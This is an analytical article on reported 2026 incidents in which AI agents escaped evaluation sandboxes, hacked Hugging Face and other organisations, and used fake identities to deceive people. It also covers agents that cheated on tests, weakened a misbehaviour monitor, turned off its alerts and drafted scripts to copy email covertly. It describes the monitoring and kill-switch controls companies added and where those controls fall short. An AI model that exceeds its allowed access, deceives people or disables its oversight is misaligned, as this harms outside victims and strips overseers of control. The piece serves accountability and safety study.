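Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to TecnoAndroid, one model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that helped with the tests. The failed assumption was that the tests had been set up correctly. This is a more ordinary mistake than trusting a sandbox with an unknown flaw, and checking that a test computer couldn't reach the internet might have caught it. Anthropic later disclosed other unintended actions, some of them on US government websites, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

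In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in its own tests of the two companies' models had invented online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. The testers had presumably expected agents with access to the outside world to keep to the test's targets. With a fake identity, an agent can do harm without breaking any software, by deceiving someone who is allowed in.

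The institute had already found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. Two earlier OpenAI models most often cheated by attacking a system other than the target.

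At those rates, even a good sandbox needs help. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, a model cheats in 12.6% of them, and a tenth of the cheating consists of attempts to get out. If the sandbox stops 99% of those 126 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^126 ≈ 72%.

### Two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one under tighter rules. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons.

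It also admitted a gap in its monitoring. Before July, it had concentrated on the agents its employees used at work and on its most advanced training runs, because it thought those were the riskiest. Putting the riskiest work first is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but it is hard to see why the laboratory ranked the hacking evaluation lower, since that combined a very capable model, missing safeguards and a task that called for breaking into software.

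The new precautions soon failed. OpenAI's August report had warned that agents might find one wrong setting in an otherwise well-protected system. Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, a model in training used a wrong network setting to reach the internet. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) calls the upgrades made since July insufficient. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October.

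The September escape did much less harm than the July one, which went undiscovered for about ten days. OpenAI says its monitors detected the September escape within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. However, California claims in a lawsuit that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system meant to close that gap. Every research job needs permission from it each time the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of somebody cancelling the permission, and that no job gets any output if Control Room itself breaks down. In that respect it works like a reactor shutdown system that drops the control rods when it loses power. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky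 AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system. The 35 seconds start only when somebody or something decides to stop the job.

### Replaying the attack

On 29 October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the agents' recorded activity from July through its new monitors. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These figures come from OpenAI alone, and Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a check of them.

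The result is encouraging but easier to achieve than it sounds, because OpenAI built the monitors after studying this attack, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. An alert also has to reach somebody who understands it. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so 30 hours' warning would have helped only if they had reacted differently. The September escape is better evidence because it was new and the monitors were running live.

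One feature of the system is aimed at failures that nobody has listed. OpenAI isn't sure that the small programs which check a model's internal activity can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends a random 5% of what they consider harmless to the second stage, where another model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent does something new once, there is only a 5% chance that the second stage will see it. If it does so in 50 separate pieces of activity, the chance of catching at least one is

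1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

This works best against agents that persist, as the ones in July did, and poorly against an agent that needs only one step. It also depends on the second stage correctly identifying what it checks.

### Four layers and no live internet

OpenAI described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The company says it uses four layers of protection, and discusses sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and controls on the wider system. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and the other controls.

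The largest change was OpenAI's decision, announced in October, to stop training its most advanced models with access to the live internet. Agents that need to practise using the web get a stored copy of it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep the rule until better safeguards justify changing it. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that Anthropic has also begun restricting access for its newest models.

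This comes close to redesign in the sense of the donotreply.com case, since OpenAI no longer has to predict which websites an agent might attack during training. But it works only if the separation holds. When OpenAI had its own models attack the new arrangement, they found more ways out of their virtual machines and a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it has dealt with both. Deliberately looking for such flaws is part of the security mindset, although agents with the same training as the attackers may miss the same flaws. The rule also covers only training. When employees use a model afterwards, it may have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages.

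OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in its September guidelines on training, and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities appear unpredictably. By November, OpenAI required every research job that used agents to be linked to an approved safety case. The company approves the cases itself, with some oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse to let the plant run.

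### Bad security, bad training or bad culture?

James Mickens isn't surprised by the incidents, though he said that people had recently dismissed work on escapes as science fiction. His group published research in 2025 on software and hardware that would make sandboxes harder to escape. He said that both the technology and the people overseeing it worried him. It is technically hard to define good behaviour and make a model stick to it, and there is also the question of who should decide what counts as good. He says even the leading companies can't guarantee that a model will behave as intended in every situation.

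Many security practitioners think OpenAI simply neglected basic precautions. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to the internal service through which they escaped. OpenAI had provided the service so that agents could install software. If Keirstead is right, OpenAI could have removed that access before the tests without knowing of any flaw in the service.

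People who worry about alignment ask instead why the agents were trying to get out at all. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* reports that OpenAI had already taken another model out of internal use because it kept working around its restrictions. He praised the company for this, but he thinks catching each escape won't be enough in the long term if training keeps producing models that attempt them. OpenAI's own review gives him some support, since it found that cheating increased during the training that led to the July attack. This resembles Arbital's point that a system searching hard can find a flaw in the scoring without anybody intending it to. It also weakens Pope's claim that training has no opponent, at least for agents that learn to exploit the tests they train on.

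OpenAI also reports that a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings when it had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The figure is the company's own and comes from one evaluation, but it suggests that behaviour depends heavily on the setting as well as on training. Good behaviour in a product may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave when testers remove the safeguards.

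Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread about as gradually as earlier technologies, argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, as the security practitioners do. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, because the methods must keep improving as the agents do. They would prioritise controls outside the model over alignment for extra funding, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

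They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development. These errors matter because their wider argument depends on institutions responding sensibly as problems appear. They still think the incidents support their argument in one respect, because the agents misbehaved visibly while still too clumsy to do serious damage. Such early warnings are useful only if people act on them, and OpenAI didn't do enough in May and June.

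### David Robinson's criticism

In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned from the company. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an inevitable human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he blamed the recent mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people at the company worked.

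In an essay quoted at length in a post on thezvi, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not, to his knowledge, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He wanted people to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture. The IAEA's experts had also stressed culture after Chernobyl. But Robinson didn't expect engineering practice to be enough, because he considered alignment a scientific problem that nobody yet knew how to solve. He wanted new research before companies built much more capable systems.

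In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accused people worried about extinction of ignoring other industries' safety practices. He later agreed that his own field hadn't adopted enough of them, and said practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz objected to the idea that the need for better practices was new, since a company has to prepare for the models it will have next. He also thought Robinson's proposals would be a great improvement but not enough for an AI much more intelligent than people.

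Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted having helped to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from what happens. He thought it had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the practice had succeeded, because if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, iterative deployment is how people found out. Both agree that some lessons come only from use. Brundage's complaint doesn't apply to those lessons, but it does apply to the period between 26 May and 7 July, when OpenAI kept giving agents opportunities to escape after it had already seen them do so.

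### Were the failures implausible?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and warned against being distracted by science fiction about rogue AI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK adds that the company had made 27 incidents public, and that the higher figure is not a count of successful attacks. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that the state was singling it out.

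By July a sandbox escape was not implausible in any of the usual senses. Agents had already escaped one in May. The mechanism was known, since OpenAI had published work a decade earlier on models that find unintended ways to score well. The UK institute's figures gave no reason to think the probability was tiny. The failure was also in OpenAI's threat model, because OpenAI had designed its sandbox to prevent unauthorised internet access. But that protection was too weak, and OpenAI had turned off or left out the other layers.

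The group's behaviour was harder to foresee. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking somebody without permission, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it felt "very weird and unprecedented". But preventing it didn't require anyone to foresee hundreds of agents cooperating, because a sandbox that kept in a single determined agent would probably have kept in the group too. Similarly, a company could stop using donotreply.com without guessing whose mail would end up there.

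The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June shouldn't be judged too harshly, since they didn't know what would follow and companies that stop work at every alert get little done. Still, stopping would have set the company back little. Suppose a week without hacking evaluations sets a company back a tenth as much as a week without training. Pausing the evaluations for a week to investigate would then have been worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding the two-week training pause in August, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. After 5 July, when staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, the chance of further trouble was surely higher than that.

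Some of the failures reported since then are more puzzling. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on its code had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts, and that it had no satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). In November it reported that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. The company guessed that this came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI can't yet say how likely either failure is to happen again, but it doesn't need to know the cause to stop agents from changing the systems that monitor them.
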